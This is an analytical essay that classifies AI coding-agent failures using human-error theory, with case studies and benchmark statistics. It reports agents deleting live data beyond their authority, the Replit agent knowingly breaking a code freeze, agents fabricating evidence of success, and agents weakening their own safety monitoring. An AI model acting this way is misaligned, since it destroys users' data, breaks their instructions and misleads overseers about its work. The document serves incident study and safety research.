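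Why the agent added `~/` is unknown. Docker makes three guesses, each of which would put the error in a different category. The agent may have thought that cleaning up included the home directory (wrong scope), thought that `~/` would have no effect (missing knowledge), or reproduced a pattern from commands in its training data (a slip). A slip is the best guess, because Claude's reading of the log counts against missing knowledge and nothing about tidying a repository suggests deleting a home directory. Using `~` without the trailing slash would have done the same damage, although Docker blames the slash.

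A correct command can fail because of a bug in the program that runs it. In *bug#30724*, Postavsky (2018) confirmed that Eshell, a shell inside the text editor Emacs, expanded a tilde even when a backslash before it should have prevented this. The user who reported the bug had discovered it by wiping a home directory. A person or agent who types `rm \~` in Eshell has not made a slip, and the bug is a latent condition.

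### The 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer later deleted the post, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes, and nobody has independently confirmed the loss. The software analysed historical stock-options data, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

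Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that the developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script could not do this in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions (Windows links from one folder to another), and the script followed them into the live project. The script logged 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The developer took the rest to be live files. The script also damaged the local Git history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

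The agent meant to delete the old mirror but deleted the project. It ran the script it intended to run, so whether this was a slip depends on how it came to write that script. It lacked knowledge if it did not know that its method of deletion would enter junctions, but it slipped if it knew this and put the check for junctions in the wrong place. The number of deleted files does not help distinguish the two, because a single slip in a script takes effect every time the script reaches a junction. Antipov reports that the script left the junctions themselves in place, which might be the result of a misplaced check, although a script that deleted only files would also have left them.

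In *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) recounts asking Claude Opus 4.8 for a way to clear out agents' temporary files. Claude identified the risk that a link in `/tmp/` could lead a deletion to data elsewhere, so it wrote a "safe" deletion script that was supposed to work only inside `/tmp/`. To prove that the script was safe, Claude ran it on Guillemot's home directory, and the script deleted the directory. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the failure to a "variable collision". The fault in the code may therefore have been a slip, but running the test on a real home directory was a planning mistake.

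Junctions, however, are a more specialized topic than links. Code that recognizes ordinary symbolic links may not recognize junctions. Python, for example, had no separate test for junctions until version 3.12, released in 2023. An agent could easily write a check for symbolic links and assume that it also covers junctions. Zhong and colleagues also list an earlier case in which Claude Code followed junctions while removing working copies of a project and deleted folders from the user's Windows profile. The same error in two unrelated sessions is more likely to come from a gap in knowledge than from two slips. The case of the 48,000 files is therefore better classified as a gap in knowledge, though examining the script could change this classification.

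### The July database

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 gave Prisma the address of a live database to use as the shadow database. This was a planning mistake if the agent relied on a false premise or lacked knowledge it needed. It would have been a slip if the agent had meant to enter a different address.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reproduces part of the Reddit post in which the developer complains that the agent "wiped my entire database" within ten minutes, something weaker models had never done. The post establishes what happened, but neither it nor the agent messages that Antipov quotes show what the agent intended.

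A slip of this kind requires a correct address that the agent could have confused with the live one. Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but Prisma's Will Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that many hosting companies do not allow this. With those companies, including Supabase, which hosted this database, someone has to supply the address by hand. If the project had no second database, the agent had nothing to mix up and must have had some reason for choosing the live address. If the project did have one, a mix-up is plausible, because Prisma's documentation stores the two addresses under similar names, `DATABASE_URL` and `SHADOW_DATABASE_URL`. The project's configuration file could show whether it had a second database.

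People make this error too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a Railway user describes "mistakenly passing" a production address to the same Prisma command. Even this first-person account leaves unclear whether the user copied the wrong address or learned only afterwards what the command does. The GitLab engineer who deleted data on the wrong server in 2017 is a clearer case of a wrong target. For Claude, a planning mistake seems more likely than a slip, because the command has a harmless-sounding name and empties the database without warning.

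A second case from the same month is easier to classify. The AI Incident Database (2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, finished a set of tests and then emptied the users table in a live database. The project's setting for the test database contained the live database's address. The agent used the setting it intended to use, but on the false premise that it pointed to the test database. The incorrect setting was a latent condition.

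### Habit and frequent patterns

Many human slips happen because a habit takes over when attention is elsewhere. Norman called these capture errors, and his examples include someone counting photocopies who went from ten to "Jack, Queen, King". Reason similarly described the mind defaulting to a frequent and familiar response.

Language models have a related weakness. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding procedure was the same. GPT-4 is an old model, and the task did not involve shell commands. A 2024 follow-up by the same group found that OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, did much better but was still more accurate on likely answers.

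This would explain the incident with the folder named `~` well. The tilde means the home directory in far more commands than it names a folder, so the dangerous command is also the more familiar one. The stray `~/` in the December incident fits less well, because commands that delete three project folders and a home directory together are rare.

The analogy between human and agent slips breaks down when it comes to attention. People slip while thinking about something else, but a model has no second task to distract it and does roughly the same amount of computation for each piece of text it produces. Sleep and a quiet room help people avoid slips but have no obvious equivalent for models. If slips depend on how common a command is, agents should slip most when the correct command is a rare variant of a common one, as with odd file names. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same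 clean-up task with a folder named `~` in one version and `old` in the other.

### Instructions lost in a summary

An agent's lapses, or failures of memory, can occur when a session outgrows the model's context, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The harness then replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary, and the agent loses anything the summary omits, such as the instruction about release 4.2 in the clean-up task.

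Zhong and colleagues found 56 reports in which an agent did not follow a user's instructions. In 28 of them the instruction had dropped out of the context, and in 38 the agent had ignored it, so ten reports fall into both groups. One agent ignored a file of standing rules that prohibited `git stash drop`, a command that discards changes a programmer has set aside. Running the command destroyed three days of work, and the agent later wrote that it tends to concentrate on the problem and not check the rules.

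Telling these failures apart requires the exact text the model received just before the command. The full transcript can be misleading because the instruction still appears at the top even if the model had only a summary by then. If the instruction was missing from the model's context, the failure is a lapse. If it was there and the agent mentioned it in its reasoning before departing from it, the failure is a violation. If it was there but the agent never mentioned it in its reasoning, the agent may have overlooked or disregarded it, and the transcript alone may not show which.

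Zhong and colleagues argue that a better model alone cannot solve the problem of lost instructions. This is true of the model that works from the summary, but a model usually writes the summary too, and a better one might keep more of what matters. Human forgetting is also easier to reverse. Seeing the archive disk might remind an administrator about release 4.2, but it cannot remind an agent of an instruction that is no longer in its context. The agent would have to find the instruction written down somewhere else.

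An agent can also lose track of its own intentions. Suppose it pauses the nightly backups while it copies some large files, and writes that it will turn the backups on again afterwards. The summary leaves this out, so the backups stay off after the agent finishes copying. Every command in the transcript matches the reasoning before it, so the intention test doesn't detect the lapse. To catch it, a reader would have to list everything the agent said it would do later and check whether it did.

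## Misread feedback

An agent misreads feedback when it overlooks or misinterprets what a command returned, including when the command returned nothing. It then often misses the chance to correct an earlier slip or planning mistake.

Misread feedback takes four main forms. In the clean-up task, they might look like this:

| Form | What happened | What the agent concluded | Command that would have corrected it |
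|---|---|---|---|
| Taking silence for success | `cp` copied the release 4.2 logs to `/mnt/archive` and printed nothing | The logs are on the archive disk | `df /mnt/archive`, which shows that the folder is on the computer's own drive |
| Misinterpreting an error message | `find` printed "Permission denied" for one folder | That folder contains no old logs | `ls -ld` on the folder, which shows who may read it |
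| Ignoring contrary evidence | `df -h /srv` still showed 97% after the deletion | The space is free again | `lsof +L1`, which lists deleted files that a running program still holds open |
| Never checking | The agent ended the session straight after `rm` | The clean-up worked | `df -h /srv` |

The last row belongs here even though there is no output to misinterpret, because `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds and the agent has to check the result separately. Skipping a check before acting is instead a planning mistake, which Zhao and colleagues call premature action, because the agent has no result to read yet.

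Whether an error counts as misread feedback or a planning mistake depends on where the false belief came from. The agent that took `billing.log` for a build log made a planning mistake, because it formed that belief before seeing any output about the file. The agent that read `sudo: not found` as a lack of permission misread feedback, since its belief came from the output. A run can contain both errors if an agent starts from a false belief and keeps acting on it after a command returns evidence against it.

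The feedback must also have reached the agent. If the harness drops an error message or cuts off the end of the output, the agent has not misread anything, and the faulty harness is a latent condition.

Misread feedback rarely starts a failure. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, output misreadings and ignored signals together made up 8.5% of the decisive errors. Misread feedback seems to do more harm by leaving earlier errors uncorrected.

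### The directory change that printed nothing

In one of those failed runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose history Git records. The session started in `/app`. At step 2, the agent searched for the repository and tried to enter it with `cd`, the command that changes the current folder. The command printed nothing, and the agent assumed that it was now inside the repository. By step 6 it had settled on this assumption, and over the next 16 steps it wrote every page of the site into `/app` without seeing an error. It didn't get the message "fatal: not a git repository" until step 23, when it told Git to collect the finished files.

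The `cd` command probably succeeded but left the agent in the same folder. Zhao and colleagues write that it failed silently, but `cd` normally prints an error when it cannot enter a folder. The agent had nested several commands so that `find` would look for the repository's `.git` folder, `dirname` would work out which folder contained it, and `cd` would go there. When `find` finds nothing, `dirname` receives an empty name and returns `.`, the current folder. The command `cd .` then prints nothing and returns exit code 0, as any successful `cd` would. Running `pwd`, which prints the current folder, would have revealed the problem.

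Another clue came at step 6, when the agent told Git to create a branch (a separate line of development) called `main`. Git normally responds to this command with a confirmation inside a repository and an error outside one, but the published transcript shows no output. Unless the transcript was shortened, something was wrong whichever folder the agent was in.

The agent assumed that a repository existed somewhere below `/app`. Searching for it was a sensible way to test that assumption, but the agent misread the result, so the failure fits misread feedback better than a faulty plan.

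### When a run is lost

Zhao and colleagues marked three points in each failed run: the decisive error; lock-in, after which the agent never recovered; and the first observable sign of the error, such as an error message or a failed check. In the website run, these came at steps 2, 6 and 23. The sign can also appear before lock-in, so that the agent has a warning while it can still recover.

Across the failed runs, the decisive error came at a median of step 7, lock-in at around step 12, and the first observable sign at around step 16 (counting only runs that had one). The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so an agent typically continued for some time after that sign appeared.

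The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step. The median steps at which the two occurred are about five apart, but these medians can come from different runs, so they do not show how long a typical agent had to recover. The gap was zero in 39% of runs and three steps or more in 44%. In 239 runs, the agent had more than ten steps to recover.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in describes what the agent did, not what was possible. The website agent could probably have found or created a repository at step 10, or even at step 23, and copied its pages there. But if an agent deletes the only copy of a file, the run locks in at that command, so useful feedback has to come earlier, for example from the copy the agent was supposed to make first.

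### Responding to error signals

Errors alone do not separate failed runs from successful ones. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered. Error signals were also about equally common, appearing in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But the agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. (These must be shares of the runs that had a signal, since 92% is more than 74%.)

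Part of this difference may come from how the study counts responses. In a failed run, a response counted only if it came before lock-in, but a successful run never locks in, so the agent had until the end to respond. The gap is still large, and it is consistent with *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents' transcripts, which found that agents often gather the right diagnostic evidence but fail to act on it. However, Zhao and colleagues took 71% of their transcripts from the CodeTracer project, so this is not independent confirmation.

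After lock-in, most agents kept working. The table shows what they mainly did:

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could no longer change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gave up | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
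| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem had noticed that something was wrong but misdiagnosed the cause. On a benchmark this mostly wastes computing time, but on a real server it could be destructive. Suppose the agent in the clean-up task deletes the old logs, but `df` still shows 97% because a running program still has the deleted files open. If the agent concludes that it has not deleted enough, it will look for more files to delete. Each deletion succeeds but barely lowers the figure, so the agent has a reason to keep deleting.

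Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones. A long repair may therefore mean the diagnosis is wrong, although harder problems also take longer to fix.

### Fabricated success

In 26% of the failed runs, the agent fabricated success, meaning it claimed a result and backed it with fake evidence. The figure in the table is lower (15%) because it counts only runs where fabrication was the main behaviour after lock-in.

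Fabrication is misread feedback only if the agent believes its own report. If a test fails and the agent acknowledges the failure in its reasoning, but then writes a file of invented results, it has read the feedback correctly and misreported it, which is closer to a violation. It would be a lapse if an agent wrote sample data as a placeholder, lost track of this when the harness summarized the session, and later reported the data as real. An agent that honestly misreads a result has little reason to produce fake evidence, so most of the 26% probably falls outside misread feedback.

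Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to a lost run, not a cause of it. In 84% of cases it began at or after lock-in, and the median start was exactly at lock-in. But this timing could also result from how annotators identified lock-in. An agent that starts inventing results has usually stopped trying to get real ones, so annotators looking for the point of no return might well choose that step. Some of those runs may still have been recoverable at that step.

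### How often agents notice their mistakes

An agent that fails to respond to an error may not have noticed it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure this directly. It analysed 2,518 transcripts: 1,851 from Terminal-Bench; 565 from SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in real software; and 102 from BixBench, where they analyse biological data.

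Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake if the agent committed to something that was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and that led away from a solution. The first mistake differs from the decisive error, which annotators identify with hindsight and which may come later in the run. A run counted as recovered if the agent made a mistake but still solved the task.

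To measure noticing, they had two Gemini models read the reasoning after the first mistake and judge whether the agent ever acknowledged that it had gone wrong, and whether it did so on its own or only after an error message.

Annotators found a first mistake in 1,122 runs. In 69.5% of these the agent never recovered, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. Without an error message, an agent noticed its mistake in only about one run in seven. In 72.6% the agent kept acting without correcting the mistake, or declared the task finished. The paper calls the combination of all three the "failure signature", but it occurred in only 13.7% of the runs. These percentages exclude another 588 runs that failed without an identifiable first mistake.

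Rahman and colleagues describe their results on recovery and noticing as "directional" because the samples were smaller than in the rest of the study. Like Zhao and colleagues, they drew on *CodeTracer* for transcripts. The terminal and software runs came from models released in 2025, and newer models may notice more.

How often agents appear to recover from errors depends heavily on what counts as an error. On Terminal-Bench, Rahman and colleagues found a first mistake in 23% of the solved runs, whereas Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of theirs. Rahman's group counted only mistakes that led away from a solution, which excludes many small errors that an agent can fix in the next command.

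Mistakes also tended to come in runs of several steps. In terminal work, 58.1% of the steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 5.3% of those that followed a correct one. This would be expected if agents build on errors they have not corrected. But some tasks are too hard for the agent, and they would produce runs of wrong steps even if no error caused the next.

### Tests and terminals

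Agents fixing software missed their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task in 72%. Agents doing terminal work usually noticed their first mistake but solved the task in only 19% of cases.

Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the environment. Software projects often come with tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should. These reveal errors that the agent's reasoning missed and confirm when they have been repaired. A shell mostly reports whether a command ran, so an agent that suspects it has configured a server wrongly may have no ready-made way to check, or to tell whether its second attempt is better.

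Noticing a mistake made almost no difference by itself to whether agents recovered from it. In software engineering, they recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they had noticed the mistake. In terminal work, they recovered in 18% of runs when they had noticed it and 16% when they had not. Most of the noticing happened in terminal work, where recovery was rare, so pooling the two fields would make it look as if noticing a mistake reduces the chance of recovery.

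The explanation is plausible, but Rahman and colleagues did not test it by giving agents the same tasks with different amounts of feedback. Mistakes in the terminal tasks may just have been harder to recover from. The difference in noticing mistakes could also be partly an artefact, because some of the software runs used OpenHands, which does not expose the agent's reasoning, whereas both harnesses in the terminal runs do. An agent in OpenHands could notice a mistake without leaving a written sign.

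If the explanation is right, telling agents to be more alert would achieve little without better ways to check their work. In shell work, the agent often has to create these checks itself. For instance, it could use `diff -r` to compare the copied logs with the originals, file by file, before deleting the originals. A software project's tests would not be enough, since they would still pass if the agent had erased the user's photographs.

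### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was comparing Gemini CLI with Claude Code. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) summarizes the account he published. He asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new folder. The agent correctly replied that it could not rename a folder while inside it, and proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files.

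According to Gupta, the `mkdir` command failed to create the folder, but the agent treated it as successful and started moving files to the nonexistent folder. When the destination does not exist, the Windows command `move` renames the file to the last part of the destination path, so each file got the same name and overwrote the one before it. The agent did not notice the error until Gupta could not find the new folder and asked it to undo the move. Only the last file survived, according to a Mashable report that Slashdot excerpts.

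Here, unlike in the website run, lock-in was physical. After `mkdir` failed, all the files were still in place, and the agent could have recovered just by looking. Once it moved the second file onto the first, the first file's contents were lost.

However, the exact mechanism is uncertain. Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows command line works and that an AI had helped him write the technical analysis. Programmers disputed that analysis in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces. One said that `move` prints an error instead of putting several files under a single name. Another pointed out that the surviving file should have been visible under the new name, but the directory listing did not show it.

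It is also unclear what feedback the agent received. The agent told Gupta that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", but it was guessing afterwards, and on Windows `mkdir` normally prints a message when it fails. Either the agent ignored that message or the harness never passed it on. In the second case, the agent mistook the lack of an error message for success, and the harness was partly at fault. One commenter had seen coding tools that did not report to the model whether a command had failed.

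WinBuzzer identifies the main fault as the lack of a "read-after-write" check, in which a program reads back what it has just written to make sure it is there. This check may have been difficult, because the agent later said that its security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder, where the new folder was supposed to be. But the agent could have copied the files instead of moving them, and asked Gupta to confirm that the copies had arrived before it deleted the originals.

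## Knowing departures from instructions

An agent commits a violation when it knowingly goes against an instruction. In the clean-up task, one agent did this when it skipped copying the release 4.2 logs because the archive disk was slow.

### Why Reason separated violations from errors

Reason became interested in violations after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. His chapter *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* describes several kinds of failure in the disaster. The planners of the experiment made mistakes, and an operator slipped and let the reactor's power fall too low. But the crew also disabled safety systems on purpose, so that visiting engineers could repeat an electrical test. They knew the procedures and broke them intentionally, so "error" did not describe this well, even though they did not mean to blow up the reactor.

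Errors and violations also have different causes. Errors arise when a person's mental processes leave something unspecified, whereas rules that specify too much can provoke violations. After each accident, managers prohibit another action, until the rules no longer allow everything the job requires. Error rates vary little with age or gender, but young men with a high opinion of their own skill are the most likely to bend rules.

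Reason's main kinds of violation differ in what leads the person to break the rule:

| Kind | Source of the violation | Reason's example | Possible equivalent in the clean-up task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | A shortcut that has become a habit | Walkers wear a muddy track across a park instead of using the path | The agent stops listing files before each deletion, as the user had asked, because the lists have all looked fine |
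| Optimising | A personal goal, such as excitement | A driver speeds for fun | None that is obvious |
| Necessary (or situational) | A rule that makes the job impossible | A railway worker stands between moving wagons because the coupling is too short to reach otherwise | The archive disk is offline, so the agent frees the space without making the copy |

Unlike the railway worker, the agent in the last row can stop and tell the user that the two instructions conflict.

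### What a transcript must show

A command counts as a violation only if the transcript meets three conditions. First, the instruction must have been in the model's context just before the command, which excludes instructions lost in a summary and rules files that the harness never loaded. Second, the agent must have registered the instruction, which it shows most clearly by restating it or weighing it in its reasoning. Third, the command must go against the instruction as the agent understood it. The agent that skipped the copy met the last two conditions in a single sentence of its reasoning.

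METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a similar criterion in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It scores 44 incidents on how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond its intended scope, and separately on deception. Twenty-five of them involve both. Concealment is some evidence that the agent knew it had broken a rule, but an agent might also conceal damage it caused by accident.

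### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 an agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building on Replit, a service that creates software from plain-language descriptions. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was supposed to change nothing. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, and the agent kept changing code during freezes despite eleven warnings in capital letters. Standing instructions in `replit.md` also required it to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first.

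According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent later wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". `npm run` starts a script that the project defines. A script called `db:push` typically changes a database's tables to match the structure described in the code, which can delete tables or columns. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he did.

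Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025) and promised a refund and a postmortem (NDTV). He also said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs" (TechTarget), so its false statement about restoring the data may have come from a lack of knowledge rather than an attempt to deceive.

Masad's main remedy was to separate the development database from the live one. Replit had used a single database for previews, testing and production, which was a latent condition. SaaStr admits it had never imagined this arrangement. It adds that Replit's design made a true code freeze impossible to enforce, so the freeze consisted only of instructions the agent was supposed to follow.

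### Violation, lapse or misjudged plan

The evidence for a violation is the repeated warnings and the agent's admission, but the admission came in response to a leading question. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, Lemkin asked the agent whether it had wiped the whole database during the freeze without his permission, and the agent agreed that it had. The agent also quoted its standing instructions, which shows that it could read them after the deletion but not that it had considered them beforehand.

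The failure would be a lapse if the freeze had dropped out of the agent's context, which is possible because Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days. However, harnesses usually reload a file like `replit.md` in each session, and Lemkin had repeated his warnings many times. A lapse seems less likely than a violation, though ruling it out would require seeing the text the model received.

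The agent may instead have misjudged what the freeze covered. Programmers often use "code freeze" to mean that nobody edits the program, whereas `db:push` changes a database. The instruction to make no changes without permission is much harder to read as covering only the program. Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company’s Entire Database and Lies About it* reports that the agent had assumed the push would be safe, but the agent could have expected the push to do no harm and still known that it was forbidden.

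Reason uses the word "misvention", short for mistaken circumvention, for cases where a person breaks a good rule and is also wrong about the consequences. He puts the Chernobyl operators in this group, and observes that violations need not hurt anyone in themselves, but that errors made while violating can be fatal. If the agent's later account is accurate, the Replit deletion is best described as a misvention. By that account, the agent knowingly broke the freeze, wrongly assuming that the push was safe.

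There may also have been an earlier error. If the records were still in the database when it "appeared empty", the agent misread a query result before it broke any rule. If the records were already gone, something other than the push deleted them. Lemkin's screenshots of the agent's explanations don't show which happened.

### Misjudged authority

Cases are hardest to classify when an agent sees a limit but believes it has permission to exceed it. Suppose a project's rules file forbids deleting anything in `/srv/releases`, and the user writes, "Do whatever you need to get the disk below 60%." The agent reasons that the user's message overrides the file, and deletes two old releases. The agent had noticed the rule but did not think it was violating it. This is a planning mistake, based on a false belief about what the user had authorised.

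According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. The company said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no "satisfying explanation".

A person can believe they have permission and still commit a violation. Reason lists "It's what they [the company] really want" among the excuses people give themselves for breaking safety rules, and an agent can make a similar excuse in its reasoning. It helps to check whether the agent doubted its permission. If it wrote that the user probably didn't want the releases deleted and then deleted them anyway, it committed a violation. If it never considered a narrower reading of the instruction, it probably misjudged its authority. Some cases will fall in between, and a reader of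 the transcript should record them as uncertain.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents exceed their authority on harmless requests. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code deleted all five. The study counts an action as overeager if the request did not authorise it, even implicitly, and the action changed something or read a sensitive location. This definition does not depend on what the agent believed, so the count could include violations as well as misjudged authority.

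One comparison helps to separate knowing departures from misjudged authority. Each scenario came in two versions, identical except that one included a passage stating what the user had consented to. Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of scenarios with the passage and 17.1% without it (13 of 76, inferred from the reported p-value). If the agent had been disregarding limits it knew about, stating them should have made less difference, so most of the 17.1% was probably misjudged authority.

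Qu and colleagues suspect that an agent given the passage only checks its actions against the text and stops working out the limits for itself. That is a problem for a benchmark meant to test judgement, but it would suit a user who wants to keep `.env.old`. The more serious limitation is that the agents could finish the task in every scenario without overstepping, so they had little reason to break a stated limit. The Replit agent, by contrast, broke one when something appeared to have gone wrong.

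The harness also affected how often agents overstepped. In the full set of about 7,500 runs, OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI did so in 5.4% to 27.7%. A second benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of its tasks. *SNARE* adapts its scenarios to provoke this behaviour, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

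### Does a violation need a motive?

Some people would object to applying the word "violation" to a model. Reason attributes routine and optimising violations to the personal goals of saving effort and seeking thrills. *Predicting Errors, Violations, and Safety Participation Behavior at Nuclear Power Plants* links violations more closely to attitudes and social factors, and errors to how well people process information. A model may have nothing that corresponds to an attitude. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article argued that an AI cannot panic, and that when asked for its reasons it produces a plausible excuse from the text it was trained on. If so, the agent's confession is poor evidence of a motive.

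However, a violation is defined as a deliberate departure from a rule, whatever the motive. Reason himself attributes necessary violations to defects in the workplace. Thrill-seeking also seems to account for few violations. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II* identified 31 violations in community pharmacies: 14 routine, eight situational, five exceptional (committed in unusual circumstances) and only four optimising. Even the optimising category includes staff who test the limits of a system they find too restrictive, which is easier to imagine in an agent than a love of speed.

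One could also avoid the question by ignoring the agent's state of mind. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) sorts 695 incidents and uses "boundary violation" for any case in which an agent exceeded what users understood they had delegated. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) has a class for safety failures that no attacker triggered, and records how each one happened but not the motive. Both approaches are easier to apply to public reports, which rarely include the agent's reasoning. But a category like "boundary violation" groups an agent that never received an instruction with one that read it and went ahead anyway, and these failures need different remedies.

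The best compromise is to call it a violation when an agent registers an instruction and acts against it, whatever the reason. Of Reason's kinds of violation, necessary violations are the easiest to apply to agents, because their cause lies in the task and the rules, which an investigator can examine.

### Choosing a remedy

If the freeze instruction was no longer in the Replit agent's context, one reminder just before the command would probably have saved the database. A twelfth warning might not have helped if the agent still had the instruction and knowingly broke it. A reminder may also fail when an agent misjudges its authority, because it repeats a rule that the agent thinks no longer applies. Such an agent needs to know exactly what the rule covers and who can lift it.

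Reason's evidence suggests that stricter policing does little to reduce human violations. In a study of 182 workers on a North Sea platform, supervision and punishment accounted for 20% of the variation in rule-breaking. Four other factors accounted for 64%: whether workers expected to break rules, whether they had the opportunity, how skilled they felt, and how well the work was planned. Adding supervision and punishment to these raised the figure only to 67%. Nobody knows whether a model responds to similar influences, but a user or a harness can at least change its opportunities to break rules and how well its work is planned.

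The British safety regulator, HSE, recommends designing violations out, making them easier to detect, keeping rules practical and explaining why the rules exist. Replit's planned chat-only mode was an attempt to make a freeze practical by letting Lemkin discuss the app with an agent that could not change it. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. That restriction would have stopped the July command whether it was a violation, a lapse or a misjudged plan. The protection is incomplete, however, because publishing the app applies structural changes from the development database to the production one, and these can include deleted tables.

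## What outage postmortems show about human operators

Human operators deleted live data from the command line long before AI agents did, and some of their employers published detailed postmortems. A postmortem describes an outage, its causes and the changes that followed. Many include a timeline that somewhat resembles a transcript, but they rarely record what the operator was thinking at each step.

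### GitLab's database, January 2017

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and discuss code. Its database ran on a primary server, `db1`, while a secondary, `db2`, kept a continuously updated copy. On the evening of January 31, 2017, spam and a background job that was removing an employee's account overloaded the primary, and the copying stopped. To restart it, engineers had to empty the data directory on the secondary and run `pg_basebackup`, which copies the whole database from the primary.

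GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes what they did next but does not include the deletion command. The categories in the table are not GitLab's, and the second belief is an inference.

| Step | Belief at the time | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Emptied the secondary's directory and ran `pg_basebackup`, which hung | This is how to restart the copying | None (the belief was correct) |
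| Treated the tool's silence as a fault | A working `pg_basebackup` would show progress | Misread feedback |
| Decided to empty the directory again | Earlier attempts may have left files there that block the copying | Planning mistake (false premise) |
| Emptied the directory on `db1` | This is `db2` | Execution slip |

One attempt returned an error about too few replication connections. The engineers raised that limit and had to lower another setting before the database would restart, but `pg_basebackup` still hung. They took its silence for failure, although the tool normally waits silently until the primary starts sending data. Neither GitLab's runbooks (its written operating procedures) nor the official documentation made this clear, and the colleague who knew was not around. Agents often make the opposite mistake and take silence for success.

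The plan to empty the secondary's directory was harmless because the engineers had already emptied it. The last step was probably a slip, since the engineer noticed it within a second or two, and people usually notice slips sooner than mistakes. The two server names differed by one character. It is unclear from the postmortem whether the engineer typed into the wrong window or had logged in to the wrong server earlier and lost track, which Norman would have called a mode error.

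According to GitLab's first incident notes, about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB remained when the engineer stopped the command. The company then discovered several latent conditions. The daily backup had been failing because the backup program was version 9.2 and the database was version 9.6. The system sent emails about these failures, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they weren't authenticated. GitLab had not switched on disk snapshots for its database servers because it trusted its other backups. Nobody had tested the backups because nobody was responsible for them.

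By luck, the engineer who ran the deletion had taken a snapshot by hand about six hours earlier for an unrelated test, which limited the loss. GitLab restored the database from that snapshot, and the outage lasted about 18 hours. GitLab lost everything users had added to the database after the snapshot: at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts. The code survived because it was stored elsewhere.

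After the outage, GitLab began taking snapshots every hour. It also planned to monitor its backups, test restoring them automatically, assign an owner for data durability, and make command prompts show more clearly which server an engineer is using. It decided against blocking dangerous commands, arguing that a safer version of `rm` would prevent only one of the many ways to lose data.

### Amazon S3, February 2017

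Four weeks later, an error at Amazon Web Services (AWS) interrupted S3, a storage service that many websites depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* explains that a team member was investigating a slow billing system. Following an established playbook, they ran a command to remove a few servers from one part of S3, but entered one input incorrectly. The command removed many more servers, including some that kept track of where every stored object was.

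AWS does not publish the command, the wrong input or what the team member believed. "Entered incorrectly" suggests an execution slip, such as a typing error. But the phrase could also describe a planning mistake, in which someone typed the intended value but was wrong about which servers it selected.

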